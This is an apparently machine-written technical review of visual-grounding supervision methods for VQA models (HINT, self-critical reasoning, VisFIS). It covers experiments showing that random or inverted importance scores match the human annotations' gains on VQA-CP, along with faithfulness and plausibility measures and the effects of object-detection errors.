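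Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose by 22.06 points. It rose by 2.90 points on "other" questions and fell by 1.35 on number questions. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the three, so "other" and number questions together can account for at most 2.90 of the 7.24-point overall gain. HINT's advantage over attention supervision is even more concentrated in yes/no questions, at 24.25 points compared with 0.88 on "other" questions. On number questions, HINT is less accurate than attention supervision.

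This pattern is awkward for a method meant to improve the use of images. Counting depends heavily on finding the right objects, and HINT made counting worse. Yes/no accuracy, by contrast, is unusually easy to improve on VQA-CP. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, point out that "no" is the more common answer in the VQA-CP training set and "yes" in the test set. A model that simply answers "no" less often will gain accuracy without using the image any better. The adversarial method fits this explanation, since it raised yes/no accuracy by 20 points with no information about which regions matter.

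When Shrestha and colleagues trained HINT themselves, the gains were more concentrated in yes/no questions. Yes/no accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%, while accuracy on number questions rose by 1.8 points and accuracy on "other" questions rose only from 47.2% to 47.5%.

On VQAv2, whose training and test answers have similar frequencies, HINT gained 0.53 points and attention supervision gained 0.39. Selvaraju and colleagues emphasized that HINT was the first method to improve on both datasets, because earlier ways of reducing language bias had lowered accuracy on VQAv2. But in these runs they also continued training on the answers to all the questions that had no human maps. Their table has no model that received this extra training alone, so the human maps may not explain the gain. In the preprint, HINT lowered VQAv2 accuracy to 62.35%. Shrestha and colleagues likewise got a small improvement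 when they fine-tuned on the whole training set, and a steady decline when they used only the questions with human maps.

### Are gradients more faithful than attention?

Selvaraju and colleagues argued that HINT worked where attention supervision failed because gradients depend on all the layers and are more faithful than attention weights. They checked faithfulness with an occlusion test, masking UpDown's boxes one at a time and ranking them by how much the score of the predicted answer changed. This ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with gradient importance and only 0.10 with the attention weights.

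A correlation of 0.48 is far better than 0.10, but it still leaves a lot of disagreement between the quantity HINT trains and the effect of removing a box, as in the tennis example.

Ying and colleagues got the opposite result with a different occlusion test. They kept or removed the boxes that each method ranked highest and measured the drop in the model's confidence. If a ranking is faithful, the drop should be small when only the top boxes are kept and large when they are removed. On GQA, keeping only the top boxes lowered confidence by 0.1 percentage points with attention rankings and by 15.6 with rankings from the gradient of the correct answer, the kind HINT uses. Removing the top boxes lowered confidence by 11.3 points with attention and 3.0 with gradients. Attention also did better on both measures in the other two datasets, though the margins of error were wide for the one that used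 Das and colleagues' maps.

The two tests differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Selvaraju and colleagues compared whole rankings and removed single boxes, while Ying and colleagues removed groups of boxes from models trained to answer with boxes missing. Still, the claim that gradients are the more faithful measure in UpDown depends on which test one accepts, though the argument that they reach more of the network does not.

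### Agreement with people after training

HINT should at least make the model's gradient-based ranking of boxes more like the human ranking. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this with a model trained on VQAv2. On test images, the correlation between gradient importance and human scores rose from −0.007 to 0.18 after HINT. In the preprint version, the correlation for a model trained on VQA-CP rose only from 0.007 to 0.06. Shrestha and colleagues got 0.10 on VQA-CP and 0.14 on VQAv2 with their own HINT models.

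So the training carries over to new images, but the agreement remains weak. In Das and colleagues' study, two people's maps had a correlation of 0.623, although that comparison used grid cells instead of boxes.

Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether HINT's correct answers were properly grounded. They counted an answer as grounded if the box with the highest gradient importance was among the three boxes people scored highest. By this measure, 29.76% of the correct answers were grounded, well above the 8% or so expected from picking one of 36 boxes at random. But for most correct answers, the model was most sensitive to a box outside people's top three.

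These checks all rely on gradients, the quantity HINT trains. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, used the model's answers instead. They tested each model on each question with all the objects in the image, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. A model passed a question if its answer stayed the same with only the relevant objects and changed with only the irrelevant ones. UpDown passed on 25.44% of GQA questions and HINT on 26.03%. Accuracy was also almost the same, at 55.53% for UpDown and 55.56% for HINT.

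Reich and colleagues took the relevant objects from GQA's automatic annotations, which are sometimes incomplete. For example, if the annotation for a question about a team's jersey color marks only one player, a teammate in the same jersey may be counted as irrelevant. These gaps affect both UpDown and HINT, so they probably don't explain why the difference between the two is so small. On this dataset, HINT seems to have had very little effect on which objects the answers depend on.

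### Image captions and trust

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied HINT to an image captioning model. No human attention maps existed for this task, so they linked 830 words that appear in captions, such as "child" and "woman", to 80 object categories that people had already outlined in the images. They trained the model to rank regions by these outlines whenever it produced one of the words. To match the VQA experiments, they used only 6% of the outlines.

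CIDEr measures caption quality by comparing a generated caption with captions people wrote. On a split where the objects that appear together differ between training and test, HINT raised the CIDEr score from 0.90 to 0.92, though the preprint version reported no change. On the standard split, the score fell from 1.06 to 1.04. The correlation between the model's gradients and the outlines rose from 0.008 to 0.17, so the explanations changed much more than the captions did. In one image with a giraffe and a zebra, the original model's gradients highlighted the wrong animal for each of the words "giraffe" and "zebra". After HINT, they highlighted the correct animal for both words.

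To test whether people would trust the HINT model more than the original captioning model, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 42 online workers pairs of heatmaps, one from each model. Both heatmaps explained the same word in the same human-written caption, so differences in caption quality couldn't influence the ratings. Across 1,000 responses, workers found the HINT model more reasonable 49.9% of the time and the original 33.1%, and rated the two equal in the remaining responses.

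A second study compared VQA models' attention maps, which HINT doesn't supervise. Respondents preferred HINT's maps in 31% of cases and the original model's in 16.5%, so they expressed no preference in about half. HINT also raised the overlap between the box with the most attention and a separate set of human maps from 0.57 to 0.63.

Both studies measure plausibility, not faithfulness, so they say little about whether the workers would be right to trust the model.

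### Self-critical reasoning

HINT supervises only the correct answer, so it doesn't prevent a wrong answer's score from depending on the same region. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, give the example of a man eating a banana. UpDown answered "hot dog", a much more common answer in training, and its score for "hot dog" was highly sensitive to the banana. An explanation of the correct answer would also have pointed to the banana, and so would have seemed correct.

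Wu and Mooney used two losses. The first is a looser version of HINT's ranking. They selected a set $I$ of six boxes likely to include the important one, and required only that the most influential box in the set outrank every box outside it. If $S(a, r)$ is the summed gradient of the probability of answer $a$ with respect to box $r$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{r \in I} \sum_{r' \notin I} \max\left(0,\; S(a_{\text{gt}}, r') - S(a_{\text{gt}}, r)\right)$$

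In the baseball example, if the set contains the bat and the player and we use the importances in the table as values of $S$, this loss is zero because the player already outranks the crowd. HINT's loss was 0.5. The model no longer has to reproduce the exact human order, which is sensible given how noisy that order is.

The second loss deals with wrong answers. Call the box that achieves the minimum $r^*$. Wu and Mooney took up to five wrong answers that the model considered more likely than the correct one, a group they called $B$, and penalized their sensitivity to that box:

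$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a \in B} w(a) \left( S(a, r^*) - S(a_{\text{gt}}, r^*) \right)$$

The weight $w(a)$ is small when the wrong answer means nearly the same as the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow". In the example, $r^*$ is the player, and the correct answer "yes" has a sensitivity of 0.4 to it. If the model ranks "no" first, and "no" has a sensitivity of 0.6 to the player and a weight of 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1. Once the model ranks the correct answer first, $B$ is empty and this loss is zero.

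Wu and Mooney compared choosing the six boxes from the human maps, from sentences in which people had explained their answers, and from the nouns in the question and answer. For the last two, they matched nouns to the names of detected objects.

| Source of the boxes | VQA-CP overall (%) | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQAv2 overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDown) | 39.7 | 42.7 | 11.9 | 46.1 | 63.5 |
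| Human maps | 49.17 | 71.55 | 10.72 | 47.49 | 62.2 |
| Written explanations | 49.45 | 72.36 | 10.93 | 48.02 | 62.2 |
| Question and answer | 48.47 | 70.41 | 10.42 | 47.29 | 62.3 |

With written explanations, the first loss alone reached 47.8%, so the second added less than 2 points. The gain again came almost entirely from yes/no questions, and accuracy on VQAv2 fell by more than a point.

Wu and Mooney also counted how often the model chose a wrong answer that was more sensitive to $r^*$ than the correct answer was. This happened on 35.5% of test questions before training and 20.4% after training with human maps. Some of the decline follows from the higher accuracy, because the rate is a share of all questions and only wrong answers count toward it.

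Ying and colleagues tested the losses from HINT and Wu and Mooney's self-critical reasoning on three datasets whose answer frequencies differed between training and test. Neither loss significantly improved UpDown's accuracy on any of them. On the dataset with Das and colleagues' maps, accuracy under the shift was 38.95% for UpDown, 37.95% with HINT's loss and 38.53% with Wu and Mooney's first loss. Ying and colleagues chose their models using validation questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set, so they could not have favored settings that happened to suit the shifted test.

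Wu and Mooney's results raise doubts about the value of the human maps. Choosing boxes from the question and answer requires no human maps and scored within 0.7 points of using them, even though it recovered only 54.3% of the objects the maps selected. Shrestha and colleagues found that even random regions worked about as well.

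## The test of HINT with irrelevant and random regions

Selvaraju and colleagues credited HINT's 7-point gain on VQA-CP to the human attention maps. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by retraining HINT and self-critical reasoning with scores that marked irrelevant or random regions as important, and accuracy rose just as much as with the human scores.

### Replacing the human scores

Shrestha and colleagues first trained UpDown on questions and answers in the usual way, then fine-tuned it with each method and averaged the results of five runs. For HINT they used Das and colleagues' maps, and for self-critical reasoning they used people's written explanations, which had worked slightly better than the maps for Wu and Mooney. With both methods, they kept the usual loss for wrong answers and fine-tuned only on the questions that had annotations.

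They then repeated the training with three control signals:

- **Inverted scores.** Each box gets one minus its human score. In the baseball example, the crowd now scores 0.8 and the bat 0.2.
- **Fixed random scores.** Each box gets a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps it throughout training.
- **Redrawn random scores.** Each box gets a new random number in every epoch, meaning every pass through the training data.

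Inverted scores are a harsher test than random ones because they contain as much information as the human scores but point the model to the wrong boxes. If HINT worked by directing the model to the right boxes, inverting the scores should have eliminated the gain.

| Training | VQA-CP test (%) | Yes/no | Other | VQA-CP training set (%) | VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown alone | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
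| HINT, human scores | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| HINT, redrawn random | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Self-critical, human scores | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 75.9 | 61.3 |
| Self-critical, inverted | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
| Self-critical, fixed random | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 70.0 | 61.4 |
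| Self-critical, redrawn random | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 69.6 | 61.5 |

On the VQA-CP test, the four versions of each method score within 0.2 points of one another, and all beat UpDown by about 8 or 9 points.

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether these differences were statistically significant by splitting the test questions into 5,000 subsets and comparing the models' average accuracy on them with Welch's t-test. Every version differed significantly from UpDown, but no two versions of the same method differed significantly from each other (p ≥ 0.3). A high p-value doesn't prove that two models are equally accurate, but a gap of 0.2 points would hardly matter even if it were real.

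Shrestha and colleagues also counted how often two models matched, meaning both were right or both were wrong on the same question. HINT with human scores matched UpDown on 83.6% of questions and the three control versions on 89.7% to 91.9%. The researchers took the high overlap as a sign that all the versions work in much the same way.

That is mostly right, but the control versions of HINT agreed with one another even more often, on 93.9% to 96.9% of questions. The human maps therefore seem to have changed some answers, correcting as many as they made wrong.

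### Why forgetting answer frequencies helps

Shrestha and colleagues argue that both methods make the model forget which answers were common in training, which can raise test accuracy.

Suppose a model answers "Is there a dog?" by adding up points for "yes" and "no". "No" was the more common answer in training, so it gets a bonus of 3 points. The image also gives points:

- On 60% of images, the evidence is clear and gives 4 points to the correct answer.
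- On 20%, it is weak and gives 2 points to the correct answer.
- On 20%, it is misleading and gives 2 points to the wrong answer.

The model is always right when the correct answer is "no", because misleading evidence for "yes" can't overcome the bonus, but when the correct answer is "yes" it is right only on the clear images. If the correct answer is "no" for 80 of 100 training questions, the model gets 80 + 12 = 92 right. If the test set has 80 "yes" questions instead, it gets 20 + 48 = 68 right.

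With the bonus cut to 1 point, the model always follows the image and is right 80% of the time, whatever the correct answer is.

| Bonus | Correct in training (of 100) | Correct in the reversed test (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points for "no" | 92 | 68 |
| 1 point for "no" | 80 | 80 |
| 3 points for "yes" | 68 | 92 |

The evidence from the image is the same in every row. Weakening the bonus lowers the training score by 12 points and raises the test score by 12. A model with the opposite bias has the highest test score.

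VQA-CP rewards models for favoring answers that were rare in training. Teney, Kafle and colleagues, including Shrestha and Kanan, point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that the answer frequencies in its training and test sets are roughly the inverse of each other. They wrote a program that reads only the first few words of a question and guesses at random, favoring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions, far above any version of HINT or self-critical reasoning. When they barred a trained UpDown model from giving its top-ranked answer, its yes/no accuracy rose from 42.98% to 82.44%.

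### Evidence that the models forget

Accuracy fell on data where answer frequencies are still useful, as expected if the models rely less on those frequencies. HINT with human scores lowered accuracy on the VQA-CP training set from 84.0% to 73.9%, and the control versions lowered it slightly further. On VQAv2, where training and test frequencies are similar, every version was less accurate than UpDown.

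The yes/no results also fit, since for both methods the control signals raised yes/no accuracy more than the human scores did.

HINT's ranking loss gives even random scores a consistent effect. When the scores are redrawn every epoch, any two boxes are equally likely to come in either order, so the average loss for the pair is half the difference between their importances. The model can't learn an order, but it can reduce the loss by making the importances more equal. This competes with answering the training questions correctly, which may be why training accuracy falls.

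The evidence for forgetting is still indirect. Shrestha and colleagues didn't report how often each model answered "no" before and after fine-tuning, a comparison that would have tested the explanation more directly.

### A loss that pushes every answer toward zero

If the gain comes from disrupting what the model learned in training, a method with no information about image regions should produce it too. Shrestha and colleagues tried one that penalizes the model for giving any answer a high score, including the correct one:

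$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A_{\text{gt}}) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}(P, \mathbf{0})$$

$P$ is the list of the model's scores for all possible answers, $A_{\text{gt}}$ is the list of correct scores, and $\mathbf{0}$ is a list of zeros. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for UpDown. This loss treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction.

They applied this loss to a fixed 1% of the training questions and reached 48.9% on the VQA-CP test. This is higher than HINT with human maps and nearly as high as self-critical reasoning. The model also kept more of its accuracy on the training set (78.0%) and on VQAv2 (62.6%).

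Test accuracy barely depended on how many questions they used, staying between 48.1% and 48.9% for every subset from 1% to 100% of the training set. This is partly because they raised the learning rate proportionally for smaller subsets.

The loss has a curious property. If the correct score for an answer is $t$, the combined loss is lowest when the model's score is

$$p = \frac{t}{1 + \lambda}$$

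With $\lambda = 1$, this halves every score and leaves their order unchanged. (The paper's main text gives $\lambda$ as 1 and the appendix gives 2, but the order is the same either way.) A model that minimized this loss perfectly would therefore choose the same answers as one trained normally, so the gain must come from stopping fine-tuning well before that point. Early on, the extra term penalizes the highest-scoring answers most, and these are often the common ones, so forgetting is a plausible explanation here too.

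### How many correct answers were grounded

Shrestha and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models' correct answers depended on the right regions. They warn that hand-picked heatmaps are poor evidence, because anyone can find examples that look sensible and others that don't. In one of their examples, every version of HINT correctly answered "tennis" when asked whether the sport was tennis or volleyball, but none was most sensitive to a relevant region.

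Their measure, "correctly predicted but improperly grounded", is the share of correct answers whose most influential box is not among the three most relevant. The table gives the share of correct answers that were properly grounded, calculated from Shrestha and colleagues' published figures.

| Scores used in training | HINT: grounded (%) | Self-critical: grounded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDown alone) | 28.44 | 18.72 |
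| Human | 29.76 | 19.78 |
| Inverted | 20.49 | 15.70 |
| Fixed random | 24.78 | 13.33 |
| Redrawn random | 24.10 | 13.19 |
| None (zero-answer loss on 1%) | 17.52 | 12.18 |

The two columns aren't comparable with each other, because the first judges relevance by the human maps and the second by the written explanations.

Human scores produced better grounding than every control signal, by 5 to 9 points for HINT and 4 to 7 for self-critical reasoning, but beat plain UpDown by only about 1 point. Most of the gap between human scores and the controls arose because the controls made grounding worse.

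The correlations between gradient importance and human scores are just as mixed. On VQA-CP, HINT reached a correlation of 0.10 when trained with human scores, about 0.05 with random scores and roughly zero with inverted scores. For self-critical reasoning, training with inverted scores produced a higher correlation (0.058) than training with human scores (0.034).

All of these measures use gradients, so they have the weaknesses described earlier. However, a test that changes the input gives a similar result for UpDown. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) ran Reich and colleagues' object-removal test on UpDown's VQA-CP answers. They report that 72% of the correct answers failed, close to the 71.56% that Shrestha and colleagues found with gradients.

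### What the controls rule out

These experiments refute the claim that the content of the human annotations caused the accuracy gain on VQA-CP. Inverted scores, random scores and a loss that uses no scores all gave the same gain.

These results don't show that the annotations had no effect on the models. Human scores led to better grounding than the controls did, and HINT gave somewhat different answers with human scores than with the controls. Human scores also led to higher accuracy on "other" questions, where guessing is harder. For self-critical reasoning, accuracy on these questions was 48.0% with human scores and 45.1% with random ones. The result with human scores was only 0.8 points above UpDown's, though, and the zero-answer loss reached 47.8%.

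A model may become more accurate on VQA-CP through shortcuts, without better grounding, because the benchmark doesn't require grounding. Better grounding may also leave accuracy unchanged because, as Reich and Schultz argue, a model needs both the right region and the right reasoning to answer properly.

The annotated questions may also have contributed to the gain, though they probably aren't the main explanation. Teney and colleagues noticed that the answer frequencies of these questions happen to be closer to those of the test set than the rest of the training questions are. Every version of HINT and self-critical reasoning trained on annotated questions, whatever scores it used, and Shrestha and colleagues reported no model fine-tuned on them with the answer loss alone. However, Selvaraju and colleagues' attention supervision differed from HINT only in what it supervised, and it produced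 no gain. The zero-answer loss also worked on random subsets of the training set.

Another objection is that errors in object detection prevented a fair test of the human scores. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) points out that object detectors often miss or misidentify the object a question is about. A box may then be in the right place according to the human annotation but describe the wrong thing, and human scores for such boxes may be little better than random ones. In the paper's GQA experiments, only about a quarter of test questions came with complete information about the relevant objects.

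They corrected missing and wrong objects during training, then tested on shifted questions whose relevant objects the detector had fully recognized. HINT beat UpDown by 1.6 points, and self-critical reasoning beat UpDown by 1.8. Under the usual conditions, both had been slightly worse than UpDown. These gains are modest, and the comparison was with UpDown trained on the same corrected objects, not with random scores. The corrections also brought no consistent benefit on a dataset that uses the maps HINT was designed for, those of Das and colleagues.

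### Recommendations for later studies

Shrestha and colleagues still consider grounding a good research direction. They ask future researchers to run the same controls and to report accuracy on both the training and test sets, since a model that uses images properly should not need a drastic drop in training accuracy to do well on the test set. Such a drop is a useful warning sign but not a strict test. In the dog example, giving up the bonus lowers training accuracy by 12 points, and any model that stops using a shortcut may have a similar drop unless it also gets better at reading the image.

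They also recommend synthetic datasets in which the relevant regions are known for every question, and tasks that test grounding directly, such as drawing boxes around whatever a query describes. Reich and Schultz later built a similar test. They kept each question the same but changed the model's description of the relevant object, for instance from a cat to a dog, so that the correct answer also changed. UpDown got only 16.27% of these questions right, and just 3.70% were right without proper grounding.

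Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers who still use VQA-CP focus on "other" questions and hold out 8,000 training questions to test the same model on familiar answer frequencies. Most researchers instead retrain on VQAv2, which hides how much forgetting hurts performance because the answers there are already more balanced. They also warn against tuning on the test set, a common practice because VQA-CP has no official validation set.

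## VisFIS: supervision that random annotations do not reproduce

Ying and colleagues designed Visual Feature Importance Supervision (VisFIS) after Shrestha and colleagues found that random regions train HINT as well as human ones do. With VisFIS, correct annotations raise accuracy on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions, while random ones lower it.

### Four objectives applied to one image

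HINT changes only how sensitive the answer is to each box. VisFIS also trains the model on altered images in which some boxes are hidden by setting every number in their vectors to −1. Ying and colleagues decide which boxes to hide by sorting them into important and unimportant, using a threshold on the human scores. For Das and colleagues' maps, the threshold is 0.55.

In the baseball example ("Did he hit the ball?"), people gave the bat a score of 0.8, the player 0.5 and the crowd 0.2, so only the bat counts as important. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", the only alternative is "no", and the model's gradient importances are again 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3.

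The sufficiency objective trains the model to answer correctly from the important boxes alone:

$$L_{\text{suff}} = -\log f(x_e)_y$$

Here $x_e$ is the image with only the important boxes visible, and $f(x_e)_y$ is the probability the model then gives to the correct answer $y$. If only the bat is visible and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92.

The uncertainty objective hides the important boxes instead, leaving the image $x_u$. Without the evidence, the model should find all answers equally likely:

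$$L_{\text{unc}} = \text{KL}(U, f(x_u))$$

$U$ gives every answer the same probability. If the bat is hidden and the model still gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.51. The loss would be zero if that probability were 0.5.

Invariance and alignment use the full image and the list of gradient importances $m$. Invariance penalizes any importance on the unimportant boxes:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{\lVert m \rVert} \sum_{r \text{ unimportant}} |m_r|$$

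Dividing by the norm of the list, $\lVert m \rVert$, prevents the model from reducing this loss by shrinking all its importances together, as it can with HINT's ranking loss. The values for the player and the crowd add up to 0.7 and the norm is 0.51, so the loss is 1.37.

Alignment compares the importances with the original human scores $h$, using cosine similarity:

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{h \cdot m}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

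The similarity is 0.69 in the example, and 1 would be a perfect match. (The minus sign makes a lower loss better.)

Invariance and alignment conflict over the player, whose human score is just below the threshold. Alignment is highest when the player has five-eighths of the bat's importance, but the invariance loss is lowest when the player has none. If the model put all its importance on the bat, the invariance loss would be zero but the similarity would be only 0.83.

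VisFIS adds all four losses to the usual one:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{suff}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{unc}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_5 L_{\text{inv}}$$

Ying and colleagues gave each of the four added losses a weight of 1 for UpDn. For LXMERT, a larger transformer pretrained on images and text, they chose weights of 0.001 for the invariance loss and one millionth for the alignment loss. Nearly all of VisFIS's effect on LXMERT must therefore come from the images with hidden boxes.

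### Accuracy and the random control

Ying and colleagues used VQA-HAT, GQA and CLEVR-XAI, but only VQA-HAT has maps drawn by people. In CLEVR-XAI, a program generates the scenes of simple shapes and the exact outlines of the relevant objects. To create a distribution shift, Ying and colleagues grouped questions by their first few words and divided each group 80/20 between the familiar and shifted sets.

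| Training of UpDn | CLEVR-XAI familiar (%) | CLEVR-XAI shifted | GQA familiar | GQA shifted | VQA-HAT familiar | VQA-HAT shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.37 | 36.80 | 51.82 | 31.80 | 37.53 | 28.76 |
| Random boxes hidden | 71.72 | 39.08 | 51.59 | 31.65 | 37.99 | 29.34 |
| HINT's loss | 71.32 | 37.96 | 51.38 | 31.99 | 36.93 | 27.38 |
| VisFIS | 72.82 | 43.78 | 54.81 | 34.88 | 38.75 | 31.21 |
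| VisFIS, random annotations | 69.70 | 33.28 | 49.82 | 29.93 | 37.16 | 27.51 |

The VQA-HAT columns cover only "other" questions. The baseline in the second row uses no annotations and trains the model to answer with a new random selection of boxes hidden each time. VisFIS beat this stronger baseline by 4.7 points on shifted CLEVR-XAI, but by only 1.9 on shifted VQA-HAT, the one test that involves human attention.

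The CLEVR-XAI result also seems partly due to a favorable split. On the original split, VisFIS gained 7.0 points over training on answers only. On three other splits that Ying and colleagues made, it gained between 2.4 and 3.4 points. With LXMERT, the gain on shifted CLEVR-XAI was 1.1 points.

Random annotations made both models less accurate on every test than training on answers only did, while correct annotations made them more accurate, so the content of the annotations matters.

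### Which objectives carry the gain

Ying and colleagues trained UpDn on CLEVR-XAI with each objective alone. They also trained the full VisFIS with random annotations for one objective and correct annotations for the other three.

| Objective | Shifted accuracy, alone (%) | Full VisFIS, this objective random (%) | Agreement with annotations, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (answers only) | 36.80 | – | 0.29 |
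| Sufficiency | 40.91 | 36.70 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 38.34 | 41.87 | 0.09 |
| Invariance | 38.88 | 44.20 | 0.29 |
| Alignment | 41.61 | 39.58 | 0.37 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 43.78 | – | 0.23 |

Alignment and sufficiency help most. Hiding random boxes, which requires no annotations, reaches 39.08% and achieves more than half of the gain from sufficiency alone. Invariance works just as well with random annotations as with correct ones.

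The whole gain disappears when the sufficiency annotations are random. Random annotations hide the same arbitrary boxes every time the model sees a question, often including boxes it needs, which may teach it to memorize answers. Redrawing the random selection each time avoids this problem, so fixed random annotations are a harsher control than they appear.

Alignment alone gained 4.8 points, while HINT's loss, which has the same aim, gained 1.2. Ying and colleagues replaced HINT's ranking with cosine similarity. In this test they also replaced its plain gradient with Expected Gradients, which averages the gradient over blends of the real boxes and blank ones. Their experiments don't separate the effects of the two changes.

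The last column gives the rank correlation between the model's importances and the annotated ones. VisFIS is the most accurate model in the table, but it agrees with the annotations less than the model trained without them. Its explanations are more faithful by one test and less faithful by another. Keeping only the top-ranked boxes lowers confidence by 34.7 percentage points in the model trained without annotations but has almost no effect on VisFIS, which is an improvement. Removing those boxes lowers VisFIS's confidence by 29.5 points, compared with 47.6 for the other model, so VisFIS depends on them less.

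### Plausibility matters when explanations are faithful

Across the UpDn models trained on CLEVR-XAI, Ying and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 (±0.19) between average plausibility and accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues had expected models to become more accurate as their explanations became more human-like.

They then measured how plausible and how faithful the explanation was for each of 4 million predictions. In one version of the test, they kept only the boxes the explanation ranked highest. They put explanations in the most faithful group if this lowered the model's confidence by no more than 1 percentage point, and in the least faithful group if it lowered confidence by 25 points or more.

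In the most faithful group, about 90% of predictions with fully plausible explanations were correct, compared with about 12.5% of those with the least plausible explanations. In the least faithful group, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy.

If a faithful explanation points to the wrong object, the model used that object and will usually answer incorrectly. An unfaithful explanation can point to the wrong object when the model used the right one, or the reverse, so it doesn't show which object the model used.

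The pattern also appeared on GQA and VQA-HAT and with LXMERT, though more weakly in some cases. It helps explain how VisFIS can be accurate even when the average plausibility of its explanations is low, because implausible explanations are associated with lower accuracy only if they are faithful. Ying and colleagues note that the relationship need not be causal. For example, an uncluttered image could make a question easy to answer and also make the model's explanation plausible and faithful.

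### Do "right for the right reasons" measures predict accuracy on shifted data?

Researchers often use separate measures to check whether a model is "right for the right reasons". Ying and colleagues used three of these: accuracy with only the important boxes visible, confidence with only the unimportant boxes visible, and how often the answer stays the same when unimportant boxes are added to the important ones. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS raised this accuracy from 48.8% to 76.7%, reduced the confidence from 55.2% to 43.6% (lower is better), and raised the share of unchanged answers from 77.9% to 91.7%. Hiding random boxes produced most of the improvement in accuracy and all of the improvement in unchanged answers.

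If these measures capture sound reasoning, they should help predict which models will do well on shifted data. Ying and colleagues tested this on 100 UpDn models. They fitted a formula to 90 of the models, used it to predict the accuracy of the other 10 on shifted data, and repeated this 10,000 times with different splits.

| Information about the model on familiar data | Correlation with shifted accuracy |
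|---|---|
| Accuracy with important boxes only | 0.333 |
| Stability when unimportant boxes are added | 0.157 |
| Confidence with unimportant boxes only | 0.021 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.863 |
| Ordinary accuracy and all three measures | 0.852 |
| Ordinary accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 |

Ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy far better than any of the three measures. Adding the measures to ordinary accuracy raised the correlation slightly on GQA, from 0.859 to 0.875, but lowered it on VQA-HAT and with LXMERT. Ying and colleagues still consider the measures reasonable goals for a model but don't recommend them for judging how well it will generalize. They tested only one kind of shift, a change in answer frequencies.

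### Measuring grounding by changes in the answer

The object-removal test that Reich and colleagues ran on HINT combines plausibility and faithfulness in one measure, Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG). A question passes if the model's answer stays the same when it is shown only the relevant objects and changes when it is shown only the irrelevant ones, whether or not the answer is correct. The second condition is needed because a model that ignores the image always meets the first. On one version of GQA, UpDn met the first condition on 77.6% of questions but both on only 17.5%.

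| Model | GQA accuracy (%) | Questions passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 55.53 | 25.44 |
| UpDn with HINT | 55.56 | 26.03 |
| OSCAR+, a large pretrained transformer | 70.52 | 26.37 |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 57.09 | 32.58 |
| UpDn with a newer object detector | 65.22 | 33.19 |
| VLR, a rule-based system | 57.25 | 36.23 |

VisFIS raised UpDn's score by 7 points. Some of this gain may come from training on images much like those in the test, with only the important or only the unimportant boxes visible. A newer object detector raised the score about as much without importance annotations, although Reich and colleagues warn that scores based on different detectors aren't strictly comparable.

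FPVG probably underestimates grounding on yes/no questions. A well-grounded model that guesses when the evidence is removed will repeat its original answer about half the time, which counts as a failure under FPVG.

Grounding matters more on shifted data. In Reich and colleagues' figures, converted to percentages, UpDn answered 57% of passing questions and 53% of failing ones correctly on familiar GQA data. On shifted data, those rates were 44% and 30%. VisFIS raised the share of shifted questions that passed from 19% to 25%, but it still answered only 32% of the failing ones correctly.

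### When the relevant object is missing from the input

Errors in object detection may have made the tests unfair to VisFIS as well as HINT. Reich and Schultz found that the detector correctly identified every relevant object for only 30% of their GQA training questions.

The usual method makes this worse because it chooses important boxes by location alone. It found an average of 5.4 important boxes per training question, compared with 2.6 when Reich and Schultz also required the right name and attributes.

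To correct the training data, they described each box with an object name and attributes, then converted those words to numbers. They did not correct the test images. The table shows UpDn's accuracy on the shifted questions whose relevant objects the detector had fully recognized.

| Loss added to UpDn | Usual training (%) | Corrected training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 62.54 |
| Attention supervision | 55.25 | 66.17 |
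| HINT | 54.83 | 64.17 |
| Self-critical reasoning | 56.13 | 64.34 |
| VisFIS | 57.60 | 68.84 |

Correcting the objects raised accuracy by 6.6 points without importance supervision, and VisFIS added another 6.3. Attention supervision, which Selvaraju and colleagues had found useless, added 3.6 points, more than HINT. Much of the poor reputation of attention supervision may therefore come from bad inputs. LXMERT benefited less. VisFIS lowered its accuracy by 3.3 points under the usual conditions and raised it by 2.8 under corrected ones, while HINT lowered it under both.

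Correcting the data requires complete annotations of every training image, so Reich and Schultz present it as a way to analyze these methods and not as a practical way to train models.

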